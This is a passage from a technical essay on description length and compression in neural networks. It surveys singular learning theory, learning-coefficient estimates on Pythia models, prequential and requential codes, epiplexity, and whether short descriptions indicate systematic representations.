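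| Starting weights | Cost of the network (bits) | Cost of the training labels (bits) | Accuracy on strings of 21 to 40 digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2,800,000 | 240 | 60.4% |
| Set by hand | 870 | 0 | 100% |

Both networks got every training string right, but the one trained from random weights had a description over 3,000 times as long and did little better than chance on longer strings. Sending the training labels directly, at one bit each, would have taken fewer bits than describing this network. The code gives a much shorter description for the network that had found the rule, so the problem lies in the training. Switching from Adam to plain gradient descent shortened the description only to 2.4 million bits, and the network no longer fitted the training labels.

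A smaller experiment suggests a possible cause. The task was to copy four binary digits using a network with 16 hidden units. Weights set by hand gave a total code of 99 bits, while the best training run from random weights gave 337. The hand-set weights took only a few distinct values, and the prior had a narrow peak at each. During training, the prior collapsed into a single broad peak, so every precise weight took many bits to encode.

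Shaw and colleagues still encountered the problem that Hinton and van Camp described in 1993. When training penalized the full code length of the weights throughout, the copying network's weights took only 3 bits to encode, but its labels took 2,640 bits, and it got 54% of the answers right.

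## Bayesian code lengths and the Pythia experiments

A variational code only approximates the exact Bayesian code, whose length nobody can compute for a realistic network. But Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory gives a formula for how that length grows with the amount of data.

A network gets a short Bayesian code if many weight settings around it work about equally well, because the sender doesn't have to say which of them to use. If one setting in 1,000 has a loss within ε of the best, pointing to that group takes log₂ 1,000, or about 10, bits. If only one in a million does, it takes 20. In general, the weights cost

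$$\log_2\frac{\mathrm{Vol}(W)}{V(\varepsilon)}$$

bits, where Vol(W) is the volume of all the allowed settings and V(ε) is the volume of those within ε of the best loss.

### The textbook cost and the singular cost

The right tolerance depends on n, the number of data points. A loss that is ε too high adds about nε nats to the code length of the data, so a tolerance of 1/n adds about one nat in total. A finer tolerance would take more bits for the weights and barely shorten the code for the data.

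The textbook calculation assumes that the loss rises quadratically in every direction. Moving any weight by about √ε then raises the loss by about ε, so V(ε) shrinks like ε^(d/2) for d weights. With ε = 1/n, describing the weights takes (d/2) log₂ n bits plus a constant. For the CIFAR10 networks, this term came to 117 megabits, far too many to be useful.

Neural networks break the assumption, because many changes to their weights leave the predictions as they were. The general law is

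$$V(\varepsilon)\sim c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}\Big(\ln\frac1\varepsilon\Big)^{m-1}$$

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, which is at most d/2, and the multiplicity m has only a small effect. Urdshals and colleagues prove that some two-part code exceeds the ideal length by λ log n, apart from smaller terms. The proof assumes that the data points are independent and that the network can represent their true source exactly. Text satisfies neither assumption well, though treating each long passage as one data point helps with independence.

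An example with two parameters shows the difference. If the loss above its minimum is w₁² + w₂², both weights matter and λ = 1. If it is w₁² alone, w₂ has no effect and λ falls to 1/2. With a million data points, encoding the weights takes about 20 bits in the first case and 10 in the second. Flatter losses lower λ further. For example, if the loss is w₁²w₂⁴, λ is 1/4.

More data can justify a larger λ. For a solution with loss L, the total code length for n data points is roughly nL + λ ln n nats. Suppose a crude solution has λ = 100 and a loss of 2.0, while a detailed one has λ = 1,000 and a loss of 1.9. The detailed solution gives the shorter total only above about 100,000 data points. A network whose description grows during training may therefore still be consistent with the MDL principle.

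### What happens to λ when a network is larger than it needs to be

Nagayasu and Watanabe (2023), in *Bayesian Free Energy of Deep ReLU Neural Network in Overparametrized Cases*, prove that a larger network need not have a higher λ when the function to learn stays the same. Their networks use ReLU units, which output zero whenever their input is negative. If a smaller network of this kind generated the data, and the inputs are bounded, the larger network's λ is at most half the number of parameters in the smaller one.

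For example, a network with 10 inputs, 5 hidden units and one output has 61 parameters, so λ is at most 30.5. A learner with 1,000 hidden units has 12,001 parameters. For a million data points, the textbook formula gives about 120,000 bits for this learner, while the new bound's leading term is about 610 bits.

The proof counts the weights that need precise values. Surplus units can have any sufficiently negative weights and biases, because they then output zero. Surplus layers can pass on a shifted copy of their input, and the last layer removes the shift. Neither the surplus units nor the surplus layers need more precise weights as the amount of data grows.

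The bound also includes a constant that doesn't depend on n but can depend on the size of the network. Under a prior symmetric around zero, requiring a surplus weight to be negative adds one bit to the code length, so thousands of such weights could add more than the 610 bits. The theorem is about the part of the code length that grows with the data.

In that part, λ/d falls as the network grows while the bound on λ stays the same. In the random-subspace experiments on MNIST, the intrinsic dimension also hardly changed over a 24-fold range of network sizes. Neither result shows that a larger network has a shorter description of the same function, though an upper bound doesn't rule this out. Language models of different sizes don't learn the same function, so the theorem can't predict how λ changes between them.

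### From λ to bits per weight

To connect λ with rounding, Urdshals and colleagues imagine a grid over the space of weights, with spacing h. Each cell of the grid has a volume of about h^d. If rounding is to keep the loss within ε, a cell should be no larger than the region of good settings, so at the limit

$$h^d\approx\varepsilon^{\lambda}$$

The number of grid points per weight is proportional to 1/h, and specifying one of them takes log₂(1/h) bits. Hence

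$$\text{bits per weight}\approx\frac{\lambda}{d}\log_2\frac1\varepsilon,\qquad \text{total bits}\approx\lambda\log_2\frac1\varepsilon$$

Suppose a network grows tenfold and its λ doubles. Its bits per weight fall by 80%, but its total description becomes twice as long. At a given tolerance, a larger network has a shorter total description only if λ falls.

The derivation has a weak step, which Urdshals and colleagues acknowledge by presenting the argument as informal. A cell can have a smaller volume than the region of good settings and still not fit inside it. In the example where only w₁ matters, rounding both weights with the same spacing requires a spacing of about √ε, or ½ log₂(1/ε) bits per weight. The total is log₂(1/ε) bits, twice what the formula gives and the same as if both weights mattered. Unlike ordinary rounding, a variational code can take advantage of the free weight.

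### Estimating λ by sampling

Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, adapted λ to the neighborhood of the particular weights that training has reached. This local learning coefficient (LLC) can be estimated by random sampling. Starting from the trained weights w*, the sampler takes steps that follow the gradient of the loss, with noise added to each, while a spring-like penalty pulls it back. The estimate is

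$$\hat\lambda=n\beta\,\big(\mathbb{E}[L(w)]-L(w^*)\big)$$

where the average is over the sampled weights, nβ sets how strongly the sampler avoids high losses, and a setting γ controls the pull toward w*. If most nearby settings are bad, the average loss is high, and so is the estimate.

The method works on deep linear networks, where the true λ is known. *From Global to Local* (2025) tests several samplers on such networks, with 100,000 to 100 million parameters, and finds that those with adaptive step sizes do best. Urdshals and colleagues used a sampler of that type. But linear networks are far simpler than language models, for which nobody knows the true λ.

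### Rounding Pythia at different stages of training

Urdshals and colleagues studied Pythia models of 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters at checkpoints from 2,000 to 90,000 training steps. They left out later checkpoints because the original training seemed unstable. For each checkpoint, they estimated the LLC. They also rounded the weights to an evenly spaced grid between −m and m, clipping any weight outside that range and choosing m to keep the loss low. They then looked for the critical number of levels, which is the smallest number of grid intervals that kept the loss from rising by more than 0.5 nats.

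The LLC rose during training in nearly every model, though not smoothly in the three smallest. The critical number of levels rose with it, so a network needed more bits per weight the longer it had trained. Within each model, a linear fit between the two quantities over a selected range of checkpoints had an R² of at least 0.98, where 1 is a perfect fit.

Other ways of damaging the weights gave weaker results:

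| Test | Relation to the LLC during training |
|---|---|
| Rounding, with m set to the largest weight | Same direction, worse straight-line fits |
| Low-rank factorization | Tolerance mostly falls as the LLC rises, but levels off late in training in the 6.9-billion-parameter model |
| Random noise in proportion to each weight | Tolerance mostly falls as the LLC rises |
| Equal random noise on all weights | No simple pattern, perhaps because the weights change in size during training |
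| Removing random attention heads, then retraining for 1,000 steps | Curves too irregular to compare with the LLC |

The R² of 0.98 is weaker evidence than it looks, because two quantities that both rise steadily during training will correlate even if neither affects the other. Plotting the critical number of levels against training steps instead of the LLC gives much the same curves. Falling learning rates could also have made later checkpoints harder to round.

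The formula makes λ proportional to the number of bits, which is the logarithm of the number of levels, so the number of levels should grow exponentially with λ rather than linearly. An exponential curve can look straight over a short range, but the good linear fit doesn't confirm this formula in particular.

The tolerance of 0.5 nats is large. It multiplies perplexity by 1.65, and on C4 it is about the difference in loss between OPT-350M and a model ten times its size. Urdshals and colleagues chose it because the loss curves bend sharply around that point, and other tolerances gave similarly shaped results. But the law for V(ε) describes the limit as ε approaches zero. At ε = 0.5, log₂(1/ε) is only 1, and the constants the formula omits may matter more than λ.

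### Why the estimates can't be compared across sizes

The estimates are implausibly low in absolute terms. Urdshals and colleagues report LLCs in the hundreds for networks with millions to billions of weights, and they list this among the method's unsolved problems. Taken literally, an LLC of 500 and a tolerance of 0.5 would mean that an entire language model could be described in 500 bits.

The sampling settings may be one reason. With nβ = 30, an estimate of 100 means the sampled weights had an average loss 3.3 nats above the trained network's. That increase is far outside even the generous tolerance for rounding, so the estimate is weak evidence about the region immediately around the trained weights.

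The LLC estimate also depends on the sampler's settings. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) estimates the LLC of one trained model repeatedly and finds that the result varies steadily with the logarithm of γ. Comparisons therefore need the same settings throughout. Urdshals and colleagues kept γ and nβ the same for all models, but they reduced the step size from 0.001 for the smallest to 0.000003 for the largest and took half as many steps for models of at least 1 billion parameters. Very small steps can leave the sampler almost stationary and the estimate near zero. A low estimate for a large network might therefore look like support for the prediction when the sampler had hardly moved. For this reason, Urdshals and colleagues rely on comparisons within one model during training, where the settings stay fixed.

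*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) identifies two further gaps in earlier work on large models. Researchers had no standard for how far the sampler may move the weights, and they had not separated the LLC from the Fisher information, an older measure of how strongly predictions depend on each weight.

Rounding doesn't depend on the sampler, so it gives a better idea of the trend with size. The Pythia models were all trained on the same text in the same order, so they are easy to compare after equal amounts of training. Ouyang and colleagues fitted a quantization formula to Pythia checkpoints. It implies that, after training on the same amount of text, a model with 6.9 billion parameters needs about 14% fewer bits per weight than one with 160 million to keep the damage from rounding the same. The larger model has 43 times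 as many weights, so it still needs about 37 times as many bits in total. If total bits tracked λ as the formula suggests, λ would have grown almost in proportion to the number of weights.

But rounding uses bits on free weights, so the true λ could grow much more slowly. The comparison also doesn't give code length at fixed loss, because the larger model has the lower loss after training on the same amount of text.

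### Measuring the volume itself

Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, estimate the volume of good settings instead of the rate at which it shrinks. They move from the trained weights in random directions and record how far they can go before the network's predictions diverge from the original's by 0.01 nats. They then calculate the probability that randomly drawn starting weights land in that region. For Pythia 31M, the probability is about one in 10 to the power of 360 million.

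That converts to a code length of about 1.2 billion bits, or 39 bits per weight. An ordinary file uses 16 bits per weight, so the estimate is a very loose upper bound. A few rare directions can account for most of a high-dimensional volume, and random sampling tends to miss them. Scherlis and Belrose improve the estimate by favoring flatter directions, but they don't know how close it is to the true value.

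Their results also seem to conflict with singular learning theory. As they lowered the tolerance, the volume shrank with an exponent of about d/2, as if every weight mattered. They suggest this is because they compared predictions instead of training loss, or because their prior limits how much a flat direction can contribute. The method may also be responsible, since a random direction almost always changes some weights that matter.

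They tested only one size of language model, but they also compared two image classifiers of the same design, and the results support the link between short descriptions and general knowledge. They trained one network normally and "poisoned" the other by also rewarding it for doing badly on a separate set of images. Both reached a low training loss, but the poisoned network did worse on new images and ended with a smaller volume, and so a longer description. This difference appeared even on training images where the two networks behaved alike. For much of training, the poisoned network had the shorter description because it was learning more slowly. The order reversed around step 30,000, when its performance on new images also fell clearly behind.

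## Code lengths taken from the training run

Scherlis and Belrose's volume estimate gave Pythia 31M a description longer than the model's own file. A description of the training run can be much shorter, because a receiver who starts from the same random weights needs only what training added. With one code of this kind, larger language models have shorter descriptions than smaller ones at the same loss, a result that neither pruning nor rounding produced.

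### The area between the loss curve and the final loss

In their 2025 paper on compute-optimal models, Finzi and colleagues estimated the information in a network from its loss curve. They began with a theorem about Kolmogorov complexity, the symmetry of information. For a dataset X and a network h trained on it,

$$K(h)=K(X,h)-K(X\mid h)$$

up to a small constant. The information in the network equals the bits needed for the text and the network together, minus the bits needed for the text by someone who already has the network.

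A prequential code delivers both the text and the network, so its length can stand in for the first term on the right. The final network's total loss on the text can stand in for the other, a subtraction that Blier and Ollivier had already suggested for image classifiers. If ℓ_k is the loss in nats on token k when it first arrives, and ℓ_final is the final network's average loss, the estimate in bits is

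$$\frac{1}{\ln 2}\sum_{k=1}^{D}\,(\ell_k-\ell_{\text{final}})$$

The network's estimated code length is the area between the loss curve and a horizontal line at the final loss, so it is zero if the loss never falls. Suppose the loss is 5 bits per token for the first billion tokens and 4 bits for the next nine billion. The prequential code takes 5 + 36 = 41 gigabits, and the final network could encode the same text in 40, so the estimate is 1 gigabit.

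The loss formula of Hoffmann and colleagues shows how the area grows. After k tokens, the loss is about E + A/N^α + B/k^β. The first two terms stay the same throughout training, so they cancel, leaving

$$\sum_{k=1}^{D}\left(\frac{B}{k^{\beta}}-\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}\right)\approx\frac{B\,D^{1-\beta}}{1-\beta}-B\,D^{1-\beta}=\frac{\beta}{1-\beta}\,B\,D^{1-\beta}$$

Finzi and colleagues use β = 0.37, from the re-analysis of Hoffmann and colleagues' data. With this value, a hundredfold increase in training text multiplies the number of bits in the network by 100^0.63, or about 18. The bits per training token fall by a factor of 100^0.37, or about 5.5, because later tokens improve the network less than earlier ones. On the compute-optimal path, the number of weights also grows a hundredfold, so bits per weight fall by the same factor.

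The number of weights doesn't appear in the result, so two networks of different sizes trained on the same text get the same estimate, but the larger one ends with a lower loss. At a fixed loss, the larger network gets the shorter description because it needs less text to reach that loss. In the invented example from the first section, the large network reached the small one's loss on about 6 billion tokens instead of 20 billion, so its area would be slightly under half that of the small one.

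Finzi and colleagues also measured the area directly for the Pythia models. Their fit was

$$6\times10^{5}\cdot N^{0.5\pm0.1}\ \text{bits}$$

which is close to the exponent of 0.63 from the formula. It gives about 19 bits per weight for a model of 1 billion parameters and 7 for one of 6.9 billion, so a 4-bit file is shorter than the estimate for every Pythia model. The two lengths should become equal somewhere between 20 and 30 billion parameters. Since the largest Pythia model has 12 billion, this is an extrapolation, and it depends heavily on the exponent. If the fitted curve pivots around 1 billion parameters, an exponent of 0.4 puts the crossing at about 13 billion and an exponent of 0.6 at about 49 billion.

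### From an estimate to a theorem

Nobody could rebuild a network from the area alone. In the example above, the receiver needs all 41 gigabits of the prequential code, and no procedure can separate out the 1 gigabit that describes the network.

The estimate may also be too low, as Finzi and colleagues explain in the epiplexity paper. The final network's loss gives only an upper bound on the bits needed for the text, so subtracting it may remove too much. For example, a receiver with unlimited computing power could search for texts that would have produced exactly these weights, and might then need far fewer bits for the text than this upper bound. The theorem also doesn't account for running time, so a program of the estimated length, if one exists, might take much longer to run than the original training.

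A theorem in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* partly fills this gap. It concerns the regret, which is the prequential code length L_preq minus the final network's total loss L̂ on the same labels. Imagine keeping a set of images fixed, drawing new labels for them from the true source and training again, many times over. The resulting weights θ follow some distribution T, and like any distribution, T defines a code. Under one condition, the average regret is at least the average length of the weights in that code:

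$$\mathbb{E}[L_{\text{preq}}-\hat L]\ \ge\ H_T(\theta\mid X)-H_T(\theta\mid X,Y)$$

X stands for the images, Y for the labels and H for entropy, the average code length. The last term subtracts the code length of the random choices made during training, which the receiver can recover by the bits-back argument. If training is deterministic, this term is zero.

The condition is that the trained network gives its training labels at least as high a probability as someone would who tried to infer those labels from the weights:

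$$Q_\theta(Y\mid X)\ \ge\ T(Y\mid X,\theta)$$

Under this condition, the regret is at least log T(Y | X, θ) − log Q_preq(Y | X), where Q_preq is the distribution behind the prequential code. By Bayes' rule, that difference equals the description length of the weights plus a second term whose average is never negative. The condition usually holds for networks that fit their training labels almost perfectly. It can fail if a network fits them badly, or if it memorizes so thoroughly that the labels can be recovered from its weights.

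The theorem gives the heuristic a precise meaning, but the code length it uses leaves out much of what the network learned, because that information is already in the codebook, which nobody can write down. For example, when photographs have unambiguous labels, drawing the labels again changes almost none of them. Deterministic training then produces nearly the same weights every time, so describing them takes almost no bits.

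The theorem probably doesn't cover ordinary language models either. After taking logarithms and averaging, we can read its condition as requiring the final network's loss on its training data to be no higher than the entropy of that data minus the information in the weights. A language model trained on each passage about once doesn't meet this condition, because its training loss is above the entropy of text. The paper doesn't test transformers, language data or large-scale pretraining.

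Its experiments suggest that the regret is related to how well a network generalizes. Across several hundred image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, the regret had a correlation of 0.92 with the gap between training loss and test loss, compared with only 0.25 for an older estimate of the information in the weights. The correlation was similarly strong on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, although three badly underfitted networks had a negative regret, which is impossible for a description length. The networks varied in depth, regularization and other settings together, so the correlation is weak evidence about the effect of size.

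### Sending choices instead of text

Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, turned the training run into a valid code for the network alone. Their method saves bits because the receiver doesn't need the actual training text, only some text that teaches the network the same things. It works as follows:

1. The sender and the receiver start with the same untrained student network, training program and random seed.
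2. The student generates a long list of candidate batches of text. With the shared seed, both sides get the same list.
3. The sender also has a teacher network, which has trained on real text. The sender picks one candidate, using a rule that makes the chosen batch equivalent to a random draw from the teacher.
4. The sender transmits the position of that candidate in the list.
5. The receiver regenerates the candidate, and both sides train their copy of the student on it. They then repeat the process with the improved student.

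The receiver never needs the teacher. Havasi and colleagues sent weights using the same kind of selection from a shared random list, but here the list contains training text.

A coin shows how the selection works. Suppose the student generates heads half the time, while the teacher has learned that heads should come up 75% of the time. The sender can go through the student's flips in order, accepting every head and one tail in three. The accepted flips are 75% heads, exactly as if the teacher had generated them. With the most efficient selection rules, the cost is close to the Kullback-Leibler divergence between teacher Q and student P:

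$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)=\sum_x Q(x)\log_2\frac{Q(x)}{P(x)}$$

For the coin this is 0.19 bits per flip, so a batch of 100 flips takes about 19 bits, plus an overhead that becomes negligible for large batches. Sending 100 particular flips would take 100 bits with a code based on the student's probabilities and 81 with one based on the teacher's. If the student already agreed with the teacher, the sender could always accept the first candidate, and communicating that choice would take almost no bits, however unpredictable the text was.

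The description of the final student is the list of all these choices, with a total length of about

$$\sum_t \mathrm{KL}(Q_t\,\|\,P_t)$$

where Q_t and P_t are the teacher and the student at step t. This is roughly the area between the student's and the teacher's loss curves. The code gets longer only when the teacher has something to correct.

A good teacher is therefore only slightly better than the student. A teacher that was fully trained from the start would make the code much longer, because the sender would have to encode the whole remaining gap between the two at every step. According to Finzi and colleagues, the earlier area estimate approximates the code length with such a fixed teacher, and in their experiments it was usually several times longer than the requential code. Qiu and colleagues shortened the code further by averaging the teacher's recent weights. At intervals they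 also reset the teacher to a copy of the student and trained it on real text until it returned to its previous loss. This adds no bits because the student isn't trained during that time.

Nobody sends networks this way, because the sender would have to examine about 2^KL candidates. Even a divergence of 0.01 bits per token would mean about 2^5,000 candidates for a batch of 500,000 tokens. Splitting the batches into small blocks makes the search feasible but lengthens the code. To measure the length without sending anything, Qiu and colleagues draw each batch directly from the teacher and add up the divergences, which takes about 2.3 times the computation of ordinary training. They also prove that a real message would be close to the length they report, and in a test on a model of 100 million parameters the expected discrepancy was below 1%. Decoding would take little more computation than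 an ordinary training run.

For networks of 100 million parameters trained on 2 billion tokens, the code used 10 to 100 times fewer bits per token than a prequential code. Its total length stayed under 400 megabits, the size of a file that stores each weight in 4 bits, on two text datasets and one image dataset. The prequential code was longer than the original file, which stores each weight in 32 bits.

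Unlike the size of a 4-bit file of weights, the code length also varies with the training data, as it should. A network trained on 5 billion tokens of random or endlessly repeating strings had a very short description. The description was longer after training on images and longest after training on text.

### Fewer bits at the same loss

Qiu and colleagues then varied the size of the network. For a text dataset split into characters and a dataset of small grayscale images, they used networks of 1.7 to 247 million parameters and 5 billion real tokens. For web text split into the usual tokens, they went up to 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens. In each case, they asked how many bits each larger network needed to reach the final loss of the smallest network plotted.

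The code length fell as the number of parameters grew about a hundredfold, and the largest networks needed well under 1 bit per parameter. With pruning and rounding, the code length at fixed loss rose instead, because these methods add to the code length for every weight, even one that has hardly moved from its random starting value.

Ensembles gave the same result. Qiu and colleagues trained groups of one, two, four and eight networks, each with 77 million parameters, on a single stream of text chosen by one teacher. The networks in a group differed only in their random starting weights, and their average prediction served as the student's prediction. Larger groups needed fewer bits to reach the final loss of a single network, even though eight networks have eight times as many parameters as one. Averaging removes some of the networks' random errors, so the group stays closer to the teacher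 and needs fewer corrections.

When networks were fully trained, with 20 tokens per parameter, total bits instead rose with network size. Bits per parameter fell as a power law once Qiu and colleagues excluded the smallest networks, but this fall was slower than the growth in size. The best language models needed roughly 1 bit per parameter. So the same code gives all three trends in the invented example: a larger network has a longer total description after full training, fewer bits per parameter, and a shorter description at a fixed loss.

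### What a short code guarantees

A shorter code also tightens the bound that Finzi and colleagues proved on the gap between a network's loss on fresh text and its loss on the training text. Without the cost of rounding, the bound is

$$\text{gap}\ \le\ C\ln V+(\Sigma+\sqrt2)\sqrt C,\qquad C\approx\frac{L(h)\ln 2}{D}$$

where L(h) is the length of the network's code in bits, V is the number of possible tokens and Σ measures how widely the loss varies from token to token. In their example, a network has 3 bits per weight, 20 training tokens per weight and 50,000 possible tokens. The gap is then at most about 1.8 nats, including 0.1 for the damage from rounding. That is a loose guarantee, but a useful one, since guessing uniformly would give a loss of about 11. At 1 bit per weight and no damage from rounding, the limit would be about 0.7.

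Finzi and colleagues first applied the bound to Pythia models rounded to 4 bits. (They left out the 12-billion-parameter model because it rounded badly. It was the only one they took from the end of training, when the learning rate is lower, which may be why.) With 4 bits and 20 tokens per weight at every size, C can't fall as networks grow, and most of the guaranteed gap stays the same. The area estimate gave a falling C, but the estimate isn't a valid code, and its bounds were worse than those from rounding at every size tested.

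The requential code removes both problems. Qiu and colleagues found that it gave tighter bounds for compute-optimal networks than a hypothetical 4-bit code that did no damage, and that the bounds tightened as the networks grew. For the 247-million-parameter network trained on characters, the guaranteed gap was 0.26 nats. For the formula to give that gap, the network's code must take no more than about half a bit per weight. The guarantee covers only the next token after a given passage, not the quality of longer outputs.

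### Compact weights or efficient learning?

The prediction is that larger networks have shorter descriptions at fixed loss. By the usual standards of description length, the network that a receiver can rebuild from fewer bits has the shorter description, whether those bits specify the weights or the training. These results show that large networks can have much shorter descriptions than those obtained by rounding their weights.

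These code lengths are weaker evidence about how the networks organize their knowledge. The code length measures the total correction the student needed during training, and larger students need less because they learn more from each token. The loss formula predicts this trend without using any information about the weights. It also predicts that the trend should level off, because as N grows, the term A/N^α approaches zero and the amount of text needed to reach a given loss approaches a fixed minimum.

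An ensemble of eight networks with different starting weights needs fewer bits than a single network, although there is no obvious reason for it to be organized more systematically. Averaging makes the ensemble a better learner, which is enough to shorten the code.

The larger networks also used more computation. For both the sender and the receiver, generating and training on each token takes computation proportional to the number of parameters. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that the gain is partly due to the extra computation, and suggest that a smaller network might compress further if a larger one helped to encode its training data.

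One version of that idea shows that the small networks' code lengths may be loose upper bounds. Suppose the receiver has already decoded a large network. It can generate text from that network using a shared seed, then train a small network on the text. The small network's description is therefore at most as long as the large one's plus a short set of instructions. If this distillation can reach nearly the same loss, then small networks exist with about that loss and nearly equally short descriptions, though ordinary training may produce different ones.

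The choice of target loss also favors the larger networks. The smallest network in the character experiment had trained on about 2,900 tokens per parameter when it reached its final loss. Over such a long run, it can accumulate many corrections without improving much. At 4 bits per weight, it would take only 6.8 megabits, though rounding would raise the loss. When Qiu and colleagues computed their bounds, they found that an ideal 4-bit code was competitive for small, heavily trained networks. Using the shorter of the two codes for each network would be fairer and might show a smaller advantage for size.

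Forgetting could have a similar effect. The code gets longer with every correction and never gets shorter when later training overwrites what the network learned from an earlier one. If small networks forget more because they have less capacity, part of their description covers information they no longer store. Nobody has measured how much this contributes. Qiu and colleagues consider it an open question whether a code could leave out forgotten information.

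Qiu and colleagues varied only the width of their networks and kept the number of layers at eight, so the trend might differ with depth. The code describes the student exactly, but it describes the teacher, which is trained in the ordinary way, only as well as the student imitates it. Qiu and colleagues point out that pruning and rounding also replace a network with an approximation. However, a researcher can round a finished Llama model, while measuring its requential code length would require training a student with a teacher from the beginning.

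The evidence supports the prediction for code length at fixed loss, but mainly as a claim about learning. Larger networks need less information to reach a given level of performance. This could be because they find more general rules, or because they have more chances to start with something useful and more computation to develop it. The bit count alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

### Descriptions with a limit on computing time

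If we ignore the computation needed to decode it, the description of a network that has learned a lot can still be very short. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess only by playing against itself. The rules of chess and the training program are enough to reproduce its weights, so the weights have low Kolmogorov complexity. But they hold megabytes of information about openings, tactics and the value of pieces, and recovering it from the rules alone would take an enormous amount of computation.

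Finzi and colleagues use this example to argue for a limit on running time. Their measure considers only programs P that can assign probabilities to the data, and generate samples like it, within T steps. Among these, it picks the one that gives the shortest two-part code:

$$P^*=\arg\min_{P}\big\{\,|P|+\mathbb{E}[-\log_2 P(X)]\,\big\},\qquad S_T(X)=|P^*|$$

where |P| is the length of the program in bits. The epiplexity S_T is the length of the best program, and the remaining bits are the part of the data that looks random to anyone with that much time. The output of a good pseudorandom generator has almost no epiplexity, because an observer who can't work out the seed finds no pattern to learn.

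Estimating epiplexity involves training networks of different sizes on different amounts of data, then adding the length of a requential or prequential description of each network to its final loss. Training a network and using it to encode data (about 2N operations per token for a network with N parameters) must fit within the same compute budget, so a larger network must train on less data. This removes the advantage that larger networks had in the fixed-loss comparison, which did not count their extra compute.

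Epiplexity typically grows with the computing budget, but under the usual loss formula it eventually levels off if the data stay the same. For a dataset of 𝒟 tokens, it approaches a limit proportional to 𝒟^(1−β), the same power of the data as in the area estimate. More computation then lets the network use the data more accurately, but the data contain a limited amount that it can learn.

But more computation sometimes reveals a much simpler explanation. Finzi and colleagues show this with cellular automata, rows of cells that each hold a zero or a one. At every step, a cell's new value depends on its own value and those of its two neighbors. Those three values have eight possible combinations, so a table of 8 bits specifies the rule. One such table, rule 54, produces moving patterns that collide and change one another.

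In one experiment, transformers were trained to predict a row of a cellular automaton many steps ahead. Networks that had to give the final row directly kept improving as the computing budget grew, and their descriptions became longer, probably because they learned more kinds of patterns and collisions. Networks that wrote out the rows in between did worse with small budgets. Above a certain budget they suddenly did better and the best description became much shorter, probably because they had learned to apply the simple rule at each step.

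This is the clearest case in which a more capable system has a shorter description because it found the general rule. But the data came from an 8-bit rule, and the successful networks had enough computation to apply it step by step. Finzi and colleagues consider such cases uncommon and expect that more computation will usually reveal more structure to learn in natural data.

A network with a longer description can also have more useful knowledge. In another experiment, networks learned from records of chess games in one of two formats. One format gave the moves and then the final position, while the other gave the final position first, so the network had to work out which moves could have led there. The second format was harder to predict and produced a longer description. After further training on new tasks, networks from the two formats solved chess puzzles about equally well, but those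 that had seen the position first were clearly better at judging which player was ahead. The extra bits apparently included knowledge of the board that was useful beyond the original task.

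## What short descriptions show about systematic representation

At the same loss, a larger network can have a shorter description than a smaller one, at least when the code records the training run instead of the weights. Getting from there to systematicity takes an argument:

1. Some larger networks have shorter descriptions than smaller networks with the same loss.
2. If two networks have the same loss, the one with the shorter description has the more systematic representations.
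3. So some larger networks have more systematic representations than smaller ones.

The second premise is the doubtful one, because it reverses the original prediction that systematic representations lead to short descriptions. Measles causes a fever, but a fever is good evidence of measles only where few other illnesses cause one. Likewise, a short description is good evidence of systematic representations only if little else makes networks compressible.

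*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) argues that compression is necessary but not sufficient for systematic understanding. A system can shorten its description somewhat by storing a few local regularities efficiently and still lack a small set of general principles that covers a wide range of cases.

### Compositionality as a compression ratio

The definition that Elmoznino and colleagues proposed in 2024 shows why length alone isn't enough. It applies to a table Z of a network's internal activations, with one row for each input. They assume that the shortest program that prints a compositional Z has a particular form. The program first writes a string of symbols for each input, like a sentence in a private language. It then turns every sentence into activations by the same rule, and finally it corrects the errors. If W stands for the sentences, p_w for the probabilities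 that make up the language, and f for the rule, the total length is

$$K(Z)=K(p_w)+K(W\mid p_w)+K(f)+K(Z\mid W,f)$$

The last two terms are what a receiver would still need after getting the sentences. Together they make up K(Z | W), and the compositionality of the representation is the ratio

$$C(Z)=\frac{K(Z)}{K(Z\mid W)}$$

A high score requires a representation that can express a lot (a large numerator) through a simple and accurate rule (a small denominator). The sentences come from the shortest program, so a researcher can't choose the parts.

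The rule that maps sentences to meanings is short when each symbol contributes separately to the meaning of the sentence. With 100 symbols and sentences of four symbols, such a rule needs a table of 100 entries. If the meaning of a sentence is unrelated to its symbols, as in an idiom, the rule needs an entry for each of the 100 million possible sentences.

A network with a shorter description can be less compositional. In an invented example, one network's activations take 100 kilobits to describe, of which the rule and the errors take 20, so its compositionality score is 100/20 = 5. A second network's activations take 60 kilobits, of which the rule and the errors take 30, so it scores 2. The second network is less systematic because it expresses less and needs a more complicated rule to do it. A network that responded to every input with the same activations would have an even shorter description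 but would express nothing.

Description length is a better guide to how systematic a network's representation is when the networks being compared are equally expressive. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) argues this for one-to-one mappings by counting them. Suppose there are 1,000 objects, one for each combination of three attributes with ten values each, and each object has its own three-symbol name. Specifying an arbitrary assignment of names takes about log₂(1,000!), or 8,500, bits. If each position in the name stands for one attribute, it takes only about 68 bits to specify which position goes with which attribute and which symbol with which value. Both systems distinguish all 1,000 objects, so the shorter description belongs to the more systematic one. Networks with the same loss are only approximately equally expressive.

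The definition is difficult to apply to real networks, partly because nobody can compute C(Z) exactly. Elmoznino and colleagues calculated it for artificial representations whose rules they had written, and they measured a related ratio where the sentences were already known. They didn't try to estimate C(Z) for a network's private language.

In one of those measurements, two networks had to invent a language for describing objects to each other. Ordinary training gave a ratio of 1, the lowest possible, which means the mapping from sentences to objects was arbitrary. The ratio was higher when the researchers periodically reset the networks and taught them the language of the previous generation, a procedure that favors languages that are easy to learn. Networks trained in the ordinary way usually manage to communicate in this game, so success at a task doesn't require a systematic code.

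The score also depends on the number of inputs. Every new input adds a sentence, but the rule has to be described only once, so a fair comparison between networks must use the same inputs.

The most serious obstacle is that the definition concerns activations, while most compression experiments shrink weights. The two are related, because anyone who has the inputs and the weights can compute the activations:

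$$K(Z)\le K(\text{weights})+K(\text{inputs})+\text{constant}$$

A small weight file therefore limits how complex the activations can be. But that limit applies to both the numerator and the denominator of the ratio, so we can't use it to tell how the bits are divided between the sentences and the rule.

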